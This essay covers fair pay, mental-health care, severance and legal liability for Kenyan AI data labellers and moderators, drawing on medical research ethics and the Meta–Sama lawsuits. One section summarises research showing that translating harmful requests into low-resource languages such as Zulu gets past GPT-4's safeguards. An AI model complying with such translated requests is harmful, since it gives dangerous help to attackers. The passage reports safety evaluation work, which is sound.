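At the time of the AZT trials, the Declaration of Helsinki entitled every patient in a study to the "best proven" treatment. Some researchers wanted to limit this to treatment the patient could otherwise have obtained, which would have made the local standard the rule. The World Medical Association rejected this change and in 2000 required researchers to test new treatments against the "best current" ones. *Microbicides Development Programme*, a paper about an HIV prevention trial in Tanzania, notes that several other bodies, including CIOMS and the UN's AIDS programme, then issued guidelines that contradicted the 2000 requirement.

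The current Declaration, from 2024, again refers to the best proven treatment. Where one exists, researchers may use a placebo or a lesser treatment only for compelling methodological reasons, and only if nobody faces an added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result. The 2016 CIOMS guidelines set a similar limit, although their commentary acknowledges continued disagreement over placebo trials of cheaper treatments for poor countries. Under the general rule in either text, a sponsor can't withhold treatment for a serious illness just because local hospitals don't offer it.

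CIOMS also has rules on care and risk that would fit data work well. If local health services can't meet participants' needs, the sponsor must arrange adequate care before the study begins. Ethics committees must judge whether a risk is minimal by comparing it with the risks an average healthy person faces in daily life, so that nobody is exposed to greater danger merely because their life is already dangerous. By that reasoning, an outsourcing firm could not give a refugee more violent material on the grounds that she had already seen a war.

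The CIOMS guidelines also cover people who work on a study. Sponsors should reduce the risks to research staff, explain the risks that remain and compensate any who are harmed. So even if ordinary labellers belong to the research team, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, those on a health study would still have a claim to protection and compensation.

### Care in the United States and in Nairobi

The best argument for the AZT placebos doesn't apply to data work, because nobody learns anything useful when a firm leaves a labeller's symptoms untreated. A firm could still say that she would have had no therapy without the job. But the AZT researchers didn't give the women HIV, whereas reading abusive text for work can give a labeller nightmares that she would not otherwise have needed therapy for.

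The local standard of mental health care would also be very low. Kenya has only about a hundred psychiatrists for more than 50 million people, and most Kenyans with a mental illness receive no treatment.

The best-known American standard comes from a lawsuit against Facebook that the moderator Selena Scola and others brought in California in 2018. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million, and the court gave final approval in 2021. The settlement covered people who had moderated content for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015. Williams, one of their lawyers, writes in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that there were over 14,000 of them. The settlement therefore comes to about $3,700 each before legal fees.

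Androvett's *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million* (2020) explains that every moderator covered by the settlement would receive $1,000. Those diagnosed with certain conditions caused by the work would also receive a payment that could go towards treatment, and might receive up to $50,000 in damages if enough money remained.

Facebook also promised to change moderators' working conditions, according to Inter Press Service's *Facebook will pay 52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD* (2020). Moderators who saw disturbing content every day would have a weekly individual session with a licensed mental health professional. Anyone in crisis would see a licensed counsellor within 24 hours, and Facebook would offer group therapy every month. Its software would mute videos by default and could show them in black and white. These promises applied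 only to moderation in the United States.

Sama's moderators in Nairobi worked for the same client. According to a Financial Times report carried by NZ Herald in 2023, they worked nine-hour shifts with an hour's break, alternating between two weeks of days and two weeks of nights. Moderators said they had to handle each item in 50 or 55 seconds, which works out at more than 500 items a shift. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it did not mandate quotas.

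Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal organisation supporting the moderators' lawsuit, told the newspaper that Sama's counsellors were not qualified to diagnose or treat PTSD and that they offered deep breathing and finger painting. Sama said all its counsellors had professional Kenyan qualifications. Both statements could be true, since a qualified counsellor may have no training in treating trauma.

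Sama said it offered the OpenAI labellers individual therapy, which on paper was similar to the American provision. But a fixed weekly session is easier for workers to use, and for a court to enforce, than access to a counsellor when targets allow. Moderators in Nairobi had to go to court for better care, and in 2023 a judge ordered Meta to provide it.

Kenya's shortage of psychiatrists can't explain every difference in care. The moderator Kauna Malgwi said she and her colleagues logged in to Meta's platform every morning, so Meta could have muted their videos, as it did for American moderators, without hiring therapists.

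Even so, the American settlement is a poor definition of good care. Its terms were what lawyers could obtain in a case that Williams considered far from certain to succeed. Weekly coaching may support someone who is coping, but a person with PTSD needs a clinician who can diagnose the illness and treat it effectively. The "best proven" standard in research would require that treatment in both Texas and Nairobi.

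Offshore workers could get care that matches American standards for less than it costs in the United States. Suppose a session with a trauma therapist in Nairobi costs $30 and takes an hour of paid time. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid, a client pays $562.50 for a 45-hour week of labelling. A weekly session would add $30 for the therapist and $12.50 for the lost hour, which raises the client's bill by about 8%.

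Finding therapists is a harder problem, because an outsourcing firm that hired several of Kenya's few trauma specialists would leave fewer for other patients. CIOMS suggests that sponsors whose research disrupts local health care could compensate by contributing to the health system. A client lab could do this by paying to train more clinicians than its own workers need. Until those clinicians are trained, it could offer workers video sessions with therapists elsewhere.

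### Four wage benchmarks for Nairobi

The same Financial Times report shows how much judgments about pay depend on what the pay is compared with. Sama paid moderators recruited from abroad 60,000 shillings a month, worth $564 at 2020 exchange rates, or roughly $2.20 an hour after tax. Sama pointed out that this was several times the minimum wage and similar to the pay of Kenyan paramedics. Crider called it a pittance. Some of Facebook's American moderators earned $28,800 a year, according to Alabama Public Radio (2020), which is more than four times as much in dollars.

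A calculation with more recent figures shows how far apart the possible benchmarks are. It takes the $15 an hour that the median American data worker earned in the Communications Workers of America survey and assumes a 45-hour week, or 195 hours a month. The exchange rate is 129.4 shillings to the dollar, the rate implied by Fairwork's 2025 figures for Sama. To find a wage with the same purchasing power, one multiplies the American wage by the number of shillings that buy in Kenya what a dollar buys in the United States. World Bank estimates put that number at about 45:

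$15 × 45 = 675 shillings an hour, or about $5.22

| Benchmark, before tax | Shillings a month | Dollars a month | Dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, from November 2024 | 16,114 | $125 | $0.64 |
| Living wage for a worker with a family | more than 30,805 | more than $238 | more than $1.22 |
| Same purchasing power as the American wage | 131,625 | $1,017 | $5.22 |
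| Same dollar wage as the American | 378,495 | $2,925 | $15.00 |

The legal minimum is the least useful of the four benchmarks because a government has to set it low enough for small local employers to afford. Sama's lowest salary, 30,805 shillings, was almost twice the legal minimum, which doesn't include a housing allowance.

Researchers usually calculate a living wage by adding up the cost of a basic diet, decent housing and other necessities for a typical family, dividing the total by the number of full-time earners and adding taxes. The table gives only a lower limit for this wage, which is Sama's lowest salary. Fairwork found that salary was below a living wage. A living wage makes sense as a minimum for any full-time job. But it would be the same for labelling street scenes and for labelling descriptions of rape, so it can't be the whole of a fair wage for safety labelling.

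The purchasing-power wage would give a labeller in Nairobi about the same standard of living as an American doing the same job. The figure is rough because it uses average prices for all of Kenya, and Nairobi is more expensive. If prices there are 20% above the average, the equivalent wage rises to about $6.26 an hour. The American wage is also a modest target, since a quarter of the workers in that survey relied on public assistance.

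One argument for equal pay in dollars is that a correct label is worth the same to the client wherever the worker lives. But $15 buys almost three times as much in Kenya as in the United States, so workers paid the same dollars would have very unequal real incomes. The Kenyan worker would also earn more than five times her country's average wage, which might draw nurses and teachers into labelling. Equal pay for equal work is most convincing for people who face the same prices, such as two labellers in the same Nairobi office.

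A client could afford the purchasing-power wage and still save money. If a labeller's take-home pay on the OpenAI contracts had risen from $1.44 to $5.22 an hour and Sama's other costs had stayed the same, the contract price would have risen from $12.50 to $16.28 an hour, ignoring tax. The same work in the United States would have cost about $26 an hour on the earlier estimate. A lab therefore can't reject this wage on the grounds that it would make hiring in Kenya pointless, though the comparison doesn't prove that every client lab owes it.

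### Why pay can vary more than care

Food, housing and schooling cost less in Nairobi than in San Francisco, so a smaller salary can support the same standard of living there. But an intrusive memory of a murdered child is no milder in Nairobi, and treating it takes about as many sessions. If the aim is to leave workers in both countries equally well off, salaries should reflect local prices, but workers should receive the same treatment, even though it may cost less in Nairobi.

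Equal treatment need not be identical. An Ethiopian moderator may need a therapist who speaks Amharic or Tigrinya, and a weekly session in English would match American care only in frequency. Someone who fled a war before taking the job may need more help than the average American moderator.

Weekly therapy sessions at $30 each cost $130 a month, more than half of Sama's lowest salary. A worker who feels well might reasonably prefer the cash, and insisting that therapy is better for her would be paternalistic. This is a serious objection to compulsory sessions for everyone, but a much weaker one to guaranteed treatment for those who become ill. Nobody can tell beforehand who they will be, and a little extra cash each month would not pay for their treatment when they need it.

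Exposure limits should also be the same in both countries, because they do not depend on local prices or the supply of therapists. If four hours a day of violent material is too much for a moderator in Texas, a moderator in Nairobi should not have to view that much either.

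## What is owed when the contract ends

A worker's symptoms can continue after the job ends, but on-site counselling and the employer's medical cover usually do not. Medical research has rules for a similar situation, when a trial ends and some participants still need care.

### The research rules

The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a clinical trial starts, for participants to keep receiving any treatment they still need that the trial found beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, the researchers, the health system or a government may provide it. Participants must hear about these arrangements before they consent, and only an ethics committee can approve an exception. The declaration also requires treatment and compensation for people harmed by taking part.

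This rule has changed several times. Under the 2000 version, every patient was to receive the best treatment the study had identified, but the 2008 version let sponsors offer other appropriate care or benefits instead. RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American bioethics network, complained that the 2008 and 2013 versions had weakened participants' access to such benefits. The current version is firmer than the 2013 one because it uses "must" instead of "should".

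Guideline 2 of CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), on low-resource settings, gives sponsors, researchers, governments and civil society shared responsibility for making a successful product available to the community at a reasonable price. If the research produces knowledge instead of a product, the community should receive that knowledge. Sponsors should also help build local research capacity, and may owe other benefits, such as better clinics, depending on what the community wants.

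Under Guideline 6, which covers participants' own health needs, researchers must at least put anyone who still needs care in touch with a suitable health service and pass on the relevant information. A draft also required them to document agreements on who would finance, deliver and monitor care. ACRP, an association of research professionals, asked CIOMS to clarify that sentence in its response, *Revision of CIOMS 2002 International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research* (2016).

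Under Guideline 14, as *Revised International Guidelines for Ethical Health-Related Human Research* summarises it, people who suffer physical, psychological or social harm from a study must receive free treatment and rehabilitation, and compensation for lost wages. They don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and nobody may ask them to waive these rights.

### Why duties might outlast a trial

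Bioethicists justify these duties in several ways, which lead to different results for data workers.

One justification is reciprocity. Participants accept risks and burdens so that others may benefit, and those who benefit owe them something in return, even if the participants stay healthy. Wages could count as that return for data workers if they consistently included pay for the risk, but in the Kenyan survey they did not.

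The principle of non-abandonment comes from medical practice, where a doctor who has begun to treat someone shouldn't stop without making sure that somebody else can take over. It protects a labeller who is halfway through therapy when the contract ends, but not a colleague who avoided the counsellor because she feared he would talk to her manager.

Other writers see post-trial benefits as a way to avoid exploitation, because a sponsor that gains a great deal should not leave its participants with very little. But this argument is about what participants receive overall, so higher wages could satisfy it just as well as care afterwards.

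Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky gave a more precise account in *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers* (2004). Ancillary care is care that participants need but that isn't required to make the study valid or safe, or to repair injuries it causes, such as HIV treatment for someone in a malaria trial. Richardson and Belsky argue that participants who let researchers examine them, take their blood and read their records entrust part of their health to those researchers. The researchers then have some responsibility for the needs they discover this way. This responsibility is stronger if the participant is vulnerable, if the relationship is long and close, or if the participant has borne risks and burdens without compensation. Any burden that providing the care would place on the study weighs against it.

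Workers entrust very little to a client lab through labelling alone, since the spreadsheet of labels it receives contains nothing about their health. They entrust more to an outsourcing firm that screens recruits for past trauma or provides counsellors. If the firm's counsellor learns that an Ethiopian moderator was tortured before he came to Nairobi, the firm has some duty to help him find treatment, even though the job didn't cause his trauma. Because a firm can reduce its obligations by never asking, employers should have to offer health assessments as an ordinary safety measure for this kind of work.

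Their theory does not cover illness caused by the work itself, which calls for a simpler principle. An organization that knowingly exposes people to danger for its own benefit should repair the damage.

### A drug and a model

Trial participants may still need the treatment after the trial ends. For example, someone whose HIV is controlled by a trial drug can become seriously ill if the supply stops. Labelling produces a filter or a safer chatbot, and no labeller's health depends on access to either. Read literally, the Helsinki rule on continued treatment therefore entitles neither data workers nor most healthy trial volunteers to anything.

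The injury rules are much easier to apply to data work because they don't depend on what a study produces. A labeller with PTSD has the same claim whether or not OpenAI uses the filter, just as a drug trial volunteer with liver damage does whether or not the drug works.

### Continued treatment for trauma

The closest counterpart to a trial drug is therapy that a worker has already started. Trauma-focused therapy for PTSD typically takes 8 to 12 sessions. Twelve sessions would cost $360 at the $30 a session assumed earlier, or about a month and a half of Sama's lowest salary in 2025. A dismissed worker is unlikely to have that money, but it is a small amount for a client. If a quarter of the 36 labellers on the OpenAI contracts had needed a full course, treatment would have cost about $3,200, or 2% of the contracts' value, which OpenAI put at $150,000. Treating all 36 would have cost just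 under 9%.

Some people need much longer, so a fixed number of sessions would be a poor rule. CIOMS's approach of transferring people to local services is sensible in principle but weak in a country with so few psychiatrists. A referral letter to a clinic with no free appointments hardly counts as a transfer. It would be better for the duty to last until the worker has recovered or another clinician has begun to see her.

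The worker also needs control of her therapy records. A new therapist may want the previous therapist's notes, but neither the outsourcing firm's managers nor its liquidator should have them.

### Compensation for injury

Someone too ill to work needs income as well as treatment. The CIOMS rule on lost wages would fit labellers well, particularly because it covers psychological harm and doesn't require proof of fault. Proof of fault would be the wrong test because staff can fall ill even when their employer takes every sensible precaution.

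Even under a no-fault rule, a worker would have to show that the job caused the illness, rather than unemployment or an earlier war, and this would be difficult in most claims.

Some governments have dealt with this problem for emergency workers by presuming that the job caused the illness. Since 2016, Ontario's compensation system has presumed that a first responder's PTSD comes from the job unless someone shows otherwise, and the presumption can apply to people diagnosed up to 24 months after they leave. A similar rule for safety labellers could require a minimum number of hours with graphic material and a diagnosis by an independent clinician. It would sometimes compensate people whose illness had another cause, but making every labeller prove her case would be worse, because the outsourcing firm holds the records of what she read and she may have no lawyer.

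### Notice and severance: Sama in 2026

Most workers whose contracts end are not ill, but they lose their income. In March 2026, Meta paused its work with Sama after reports that Kenyan annotators had viewed private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people using the toilet or having sex. Meta then ended the work, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards (Booth, 2026, *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract*).

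On 16 April Sama issued a redundancy notice affecting 1,108 employees in Nairobi. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried to keep the contract and was following Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. That section requires a month's warning of a planned redundancy, a month's notice or a month's wages instead, and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service.

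The Oversight Lab, an organisation advising the workers, told Booth that the workers had received six days' notice. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* reports that Sama expected the layoffs to take effect later in April. On either account the workers had at most two weeks, although wages in place of notice could have partly compensated for the short notice. Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that requires Kenyan employers to prove that a job has become unnecessary. The ruling may not help these workers much, since the loss of Meta's contract is fairly strong proof.

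Neither Booth nor AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports what severance anyone received. The legal minimum severance for someone with two years' service on Sama's lowest salary would be about $238, plus another $238 if Sama paid wages instead of giving notice. People whose fixed-term contracts were about to lapse may have had no claim to severance.

When Meta dismissed some of its own American staff that spring, it offered them 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health insurance premiums (Quartz, 2026). An employee with two years' service would get 20 weeks' pay, compared with just over four for the Sama worker. If all 1,108 people had been on the lowest salary with two years' service, closing that gap would have cost just under $1 million. American law doesn't require severance, so the package reflects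 what Meta considered decent for its own staff. Meta did not employ the Sama workers, and the comparison doesn't show what it legally owed them.

Sama's notice, quoted in The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, said that staff had consistently had full medical benefits and on-site counselling by licensed practitioners. Workers who lose access to the site can't easily use that counselling. But in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, promised counselling and transition assistance for those leaving. Meta told AP that it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide on-site support from trained practitioners, but these requirements don't cover workers after they leave.

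In April, Sama had planned to continue its annotation and model evaluation work. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. A worker who developed symptoms that month could no longer count on Sama for the counselling it had offered her in the spring.

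The labour rights group Equidem's statement *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta's evasion* argues that Meta should have corrected the harms at Sama instead of cutting ties. Sometimes a client has good reason to leave a bad supplier, and a rule that it must stay would protect the supplier as well as the staff. But the annotators didn't set the standards that Meta complained about. A client that leaves over a supplier's standards could reasonably pay for a proper notice period and continued care for the workers, preferably not through the supplier it no longer trusts.

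### Notice and severance: Remotasks in 2024

Workers on Scale AI's platform Remotasks had even less protection. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes the email that ended their work. In it, Remotasks said it was discontinuing operations in their location "effective March 8, 2024", had removed them from their current project and would pay for completed work through their usual payment account. It gave no specific reason. Workers were sharing the email on the evening of 12 March, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024). If the email arrived that day, they were notified four days after the closure.

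The promise of payment is disputed. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) collects interviews by the former Sama labeller, who also worked on Remotasks. In December 2023, AirTM, the service that paid these workers, announced that it was investigating money from Remotasks, and they found they couldn't withdraw it. AirTM later froze accounts, saying that workers had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One man, Chris, could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another, Victor, had needed the money for his child's medical bills.

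The company told CBS News that it had paid for all work done in line with its community guidelines. Ephantus Kanyugi, who also worked on the platform, said it would close workers' accounts the day before payday and accuse them of breaking a policy. Both statements could be true, because Remotasks decided who had broken its guidelines. Some workers probably did cheat, for instance by sharing accounts, but without an independent appeal, honest workers had no way to prove they were owed money.

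Okinyi found his interviewees among people who had lost out, so his interviews don't show how many of the thousands of closed accounts held unpaid earnings. The lack of severance or continued care is less surprising, because Remotasks treated the workers as independent contractors. One of them, Faustine, described a lack of mental health support even for people still reviewing graphic content.

A platform could easily do better by announcing a closure a month ahead, paying all undisputed earnings at once and sending disputed ones to an outside arbitrator. If it had to leave sooner, it could pay each person four weeks of their recent average earnings. That would be about $54 for someone earning $59 a month, the average in the Egyptian survey. People who depended on the platform would get more than casual workers, which seems right.

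### Models that work in the workers' languages

CIOMS also wants host communities to share in what the research produces. For Kenya, the natural equivalent would be AI systems that are as safe in Swahili as in English.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded with 79% of the requests.

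More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap, at least for ordinary requests. In 2025, government AI institutes led by Singapore's, with Kenya among the participants, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Automated judges were less reliable in some languages than in others, so people still had to check the answers. The models and prompts differ from those of 2023, so comparing the two results doesn't establish a trend, and two open-weight models can't represent the best chatbots of late 2026.

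Researchers have also given these languages little attention. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field's focus on English was growing. Even widely spoken languages such as Chinese received far less study than English.

Safer models in Swahili would benefit East Africa, but they would be a poor way to compensate labellers. Millions of people who never labelled anything would gain as much as those who did, and labellers who have nightmares would still have them. Client labs also have their own reasons to make models safer in African languages, since anyone can translate a dangerous request into Zulu. Doing so would require people, many of them presumably in Nairobi, to read and write abusive material in these languages. That would bring more work, perhaps better paid because the skill is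 scarcer, but also more exposure to harmful content.

It makes sense to treat language safety as something a lab owes its users wherever it sells a chatbot. A lab that has relied on Kenyan labour for years has an extra reason to start with Kenyan languages, but it shouldn't count what it spends on that work towards what it owes injured workers.

### Who pays when symptoms appear late

PTSD can take more than six months to develop fully. A 2007 review by Bernice Andrews and colleagues found that these delayed cases made up about 15% of PTSD cases among civilians and 38% in the military. Delayed PTSD with no earlier symptoms was rare. Assessing workers when they leave the job and again six months later would therefore catch many of them before they became seriously ill. Someone would have to pay for the assessments and the treatment that follows.

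The employer is the obvious party to pay what is owed, but Sama's liquidation shows the risk of relying on it. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* describes shrinking margins and ever shorter contracts, which leave such firms little to set aside. Claims can also be very large. In the lawsuit Muthoni reports, the 30 former moderators are asking for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. Kenya's public health system could treat some people, but Kenyan taxpayers would then be subsidising American companies' content filters.

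If the supplier fails to pay for a labeller's treatment, the client should cover it and then try to recover the cost from the supplier. The client chose the material, still uses the result and usually still has money. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Oversight Lab is calling for compensation because the current system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits. A client can fairly object that its price already included care, so it would be paying twice, but it chose the supplier and could have required the supplier to set money aside, whereas the labeller could do neither.

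Many people have worked for several clients. A simple way to divide the bill is by hours of exposure:

client's share = hours of disturbing material for that client / total hours of disturbing material

If a worker spent 300 hours labelling abusive text for one lab and 900 hours moderating for another company, the lab would pay a quarter of the cost of her treatment. Hours are a crude measure, since an hour of violent video may do more damage than an hour of text. The method also needs records that remain available even if the outsourcing firm closes, so each worker should get a copy of her own records, with the clients' names or at least a code that an independent body can trace to them.

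### Insurance or a trust

Clients could meet these costs through insurance, but only an "occurrence" policy would cover symptoms that appear late. It covers exposure that took place during the insured period, whenever the claim arrives. A "claims-made" policy pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force, so a worker who falls ill a year after an outsourcing firm closes and stops paying premiums gets nothing.

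Insurance can encourage prevention if firms with lower quotas and better care pay lower premiums. However, insurers have little data for setting premiums, since nobody knows how often text labellers become ill. They may charge high premiums because of that uncertainty or exclude psychological injury, and they have a financial reason to dispute what caused each illness.

The other option is a trust, into which clients would pay a fixed levy for every hour of disturbing work. The money would be legally separate from the outsourcing firm, so the firm's creditors could not take it. A rough estimate of the levy starts with $1,074 for each worker who becomes ill, made up of $360 for therapy and $714 for three months' wages at Sama's lowest salary. Each worker is assumed to do 1,000 hours before leaving, and assessments and administration are assumed to add 25%.

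| Assumption | Levy per hour | Share of a $12.50 hourly price |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of workers need treatment and three months' wages | $0.35 | 2.8% |
| The same, and 5% also receive two years' wages for lasting illness | $0.71 | 5.6% |
| 63% need treatment and three months' wages | $0.85 | 6.8% |

The 26% is the share of moderators with probable PTSD in the Gauthier study, and the 63% is the lowest possible rate of severe PTSD among all 185 claimants in Nairobi. The basic cost looks affordable, although the levy would have to be higher if people left after fewer hours but became ill just as often. It also wouldn't pay for damages on the scale of Facebook's American settlement.

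The garment industry has tried both a fund set up after a disaster and one arranged in advance. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, the International Labour Organization set up a trust fund for victims, to which clothing brands could contribute. Because contributions were voluntary, the fund did not reach its $30 million target until June 2015. Since 2022 some brands have paid about 0.02% of the value of their purchases from Bangladesh into a pilot scheme that tops up compensation for workplace deaths and permanent disabilities. A fund arranged in advance is better for data workers, because they need treatment soon after they fall ill.

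The money would also be easier to collect from clients than from suppliers. Tech Policy Press cites SOMO's finding that almost 500 companies are active in data collection and labelling, while a handful of technology giants buy much of the work. A lab that refused to join would have lower costs than its rivals, but at 35 to 85 cents an hour the advantage would be small.

A flat levy would give a careless client no reason to improve, so the rate should rise with the severity of the material and the daily quota. Independent clinicians should decide claims, and workers' organisations should have seats on the board, because donors running the fund would have the same reason as an insurer to reject claims. A trust that pays modest sums without proof of fault shouldn't require workers to give up the right to sue a negligent company. A court could deduct the trust's payments from any damages.

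## Which companies the law holds responsible

Client labs could join such a trust voluntarily, but injured workers can force them to pay only if the law holds a client responsible for harm to another company's employees. The main test of this is in Kenya, where former Facebook moderators have been suing Meta and Sama since 2022. In November 2026 Ngugi still described the case as a test of whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them.

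### Daniel Motaung's case

Motaung filed his petition on 10 May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he argues that luring people to Nairobi with misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour and human trafficking, and that Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union. He wants compensation for current and former moderators and an independent human rights audit of Sama's office. He also wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees, which would make the home-country standard a legal right.

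Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta says it was never his employer. In 2022 Meta asked the court to drop it from the case because its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland, not Kenya.

In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to throw out Motaung's claim against Meta. Motaung had not obtained permission to deliver court papers to companies abroad, and the judge gave him a chance to correct this, according to the passage quoted by Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Many reports presented the decision more broadly, as a ruling that Kenya could try Meta. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024, after what the media scholar Toussaint Nothias describes as a year of technical argument. Nothias thinks Meta was mainly trying to stall.

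### The dismissed moderators

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content for Facebook, and 260 moderators were due to lose their jobs. Forty-three of them sued in March, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, and the group later grew to about 185. They say the redundancies were a punishment for organising and speaking up, and that Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Each is asking for a year's gross salary and 30 million shillings (about $230,000) in damages.

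Kenya's Court of Appeal set out the companies' defences in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). Meta said that the contracts named Sama as the employer and that it had no part in recruitment, so it could not stop Sama from ending contracts that Meta had not signed. Sama agreed that it was the employer and described Meta as a client buying a service. It also said it had consulted the moderators before the redundancies. Majorel said it was free to choose its own staff and had already recruited and begun training them.

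Sama's leaving package included severance, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of "wellness support". The moderators said that to receive their money they had to sign a promise not to disparage the company.

In April 2023 Justice Mathews Nderi ruled that the employment court could hear the claims against Meta. In his view, it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or virtual space, as long as they occurred within the court's jurisdiction in Kenya. He left the disputed facts for the trial.

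Justice Byram Ongaya went much further on 2 June. In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), at Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, he called Meta the "principal" employer and Sama its agent. He relied on Meta's ownership of the work. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, he also noted that Meta supplied the digital workspace and technology, and that the moderators had to meet its performance and accuracy targets. Kenya's Employment Act counts an employer's agents and managers as employers too, so Ongaya could hold both companies responsible. The moderators had asked him only for interim orders, which protect people's position until a trial. To get them, claimants must show a case that looks likely to succeed and a risk of harm that money could not repair.

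Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the moderators, announced the result in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*. It called Facebook the "true employer", a phrase that became better known than the judge's own wording.

Ongaya also saw no valid reason for the redundancies, because Meta still needed moderators and had moved the work to Majorel. He ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators in their jobs. He found the work "inherently hazardous" and ordered the companies to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of wellness counselling. One moderator had told the court that Sama's counsellors did little except nod and listen for 30 to 45 minutes.

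That August the two sides agreed to mediation, to be led by Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga. They had 21 days to settle but did not reach an agreement. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of repeatedly asking for more time and then refusing to take responsibility.

The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for disobeying its orders, including those on pay. Nderi refused in December 2023. He found that Meta had used lawful measures throughout the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta*. In a statement carried by DW's *Kenya*, Foxglove's director said afterwards that the June ruling remained the most important one. The moderators lost the benefit of that ruling nine months later.

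### What the Court of Appeal upheld and set aside

On 20 September 2024 three appeal judges decided both sets of appeals. They dismissed Meta's challenge to jurisdiction, so both cases could go to trial with Meta as a defendant. But they set aside Ongaya's orders, including the one for psychiatric care. According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the judges said he had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed questions and decided the parties' rights before any trial.

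The appeal judges also thought it unfair to make such orders before hearing the companies' side, as Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*. Ongaya had excluded several of the companies' sworn statements because of formal defects. The appeal judges left the question of whether Meta was the employer for the trial, where the moderators can present the same evidence about Meta's software and targets.

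The June 2023 finding that Meta was the moderators' true employer was later set aside, a major loss for them that is easy to miss. Nothias's account, based on a talk he gave in March 2026, describes the finding and Meta's failed appeal on jurisdiction but omits that later decision. For now, the June 2023 ruling is useful as an example of how a judge might reason, but it doesn't bind Meta or anyone else.

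The employment court postponed a further ruling in February 2026. In April it ordered witnesses to appear for cross-examination, including Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director who had sworn a statement for the company. The moderators say her statement is misleading, including where she denies that Meta took part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also summoned people who had made statements for Sama and for Kenya's workplace safety authorities, and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition.

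The order was procedural, although Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* presented it as a defeat for Meta. Cross-examination lets a judge test a witness's statement, and the judge may end up believing O'Hanlon. The moderators did benefit, because the two petitions, now joined, can move towards a full hearing after four years of preliminary arguments.

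Sama's liquidation makes the question of Meta's responsibility more urgent. Perrigo reports that Sama cited lawsuits as a reason for closing. If the moderators win only against Sama, they may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors, so a judgment against Meta would be worth far more.

### The smart-glasses lawsuit

The lawsuit by 30 former Sama workers, reported in August 2026, is the closest of these cases to safety labelling. Although the headline calls them moderators, the lead claimant, known in court as MAE, says he classified, transcribed, annotated and labelled images, audio and video for Meta. Muthoni reports that some of the material came from Meta's smart glasses and was used to train its AI. The workers also filed what appears to be a training manual, with instructions to write answers that a human user would find helpful.

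MAE says that everything he saw on his first day was sexual, that his job description had not mentioned such material, and that Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign when he protested. He also says the material included sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18. Sama warned staff about confidentiality after news of the glasses project leaked, then dismissed him on 30 April. He believes Sama did this to obstruct the workers' grievances, but Sama had attributed the redundancies to the loss of Meta's contract.

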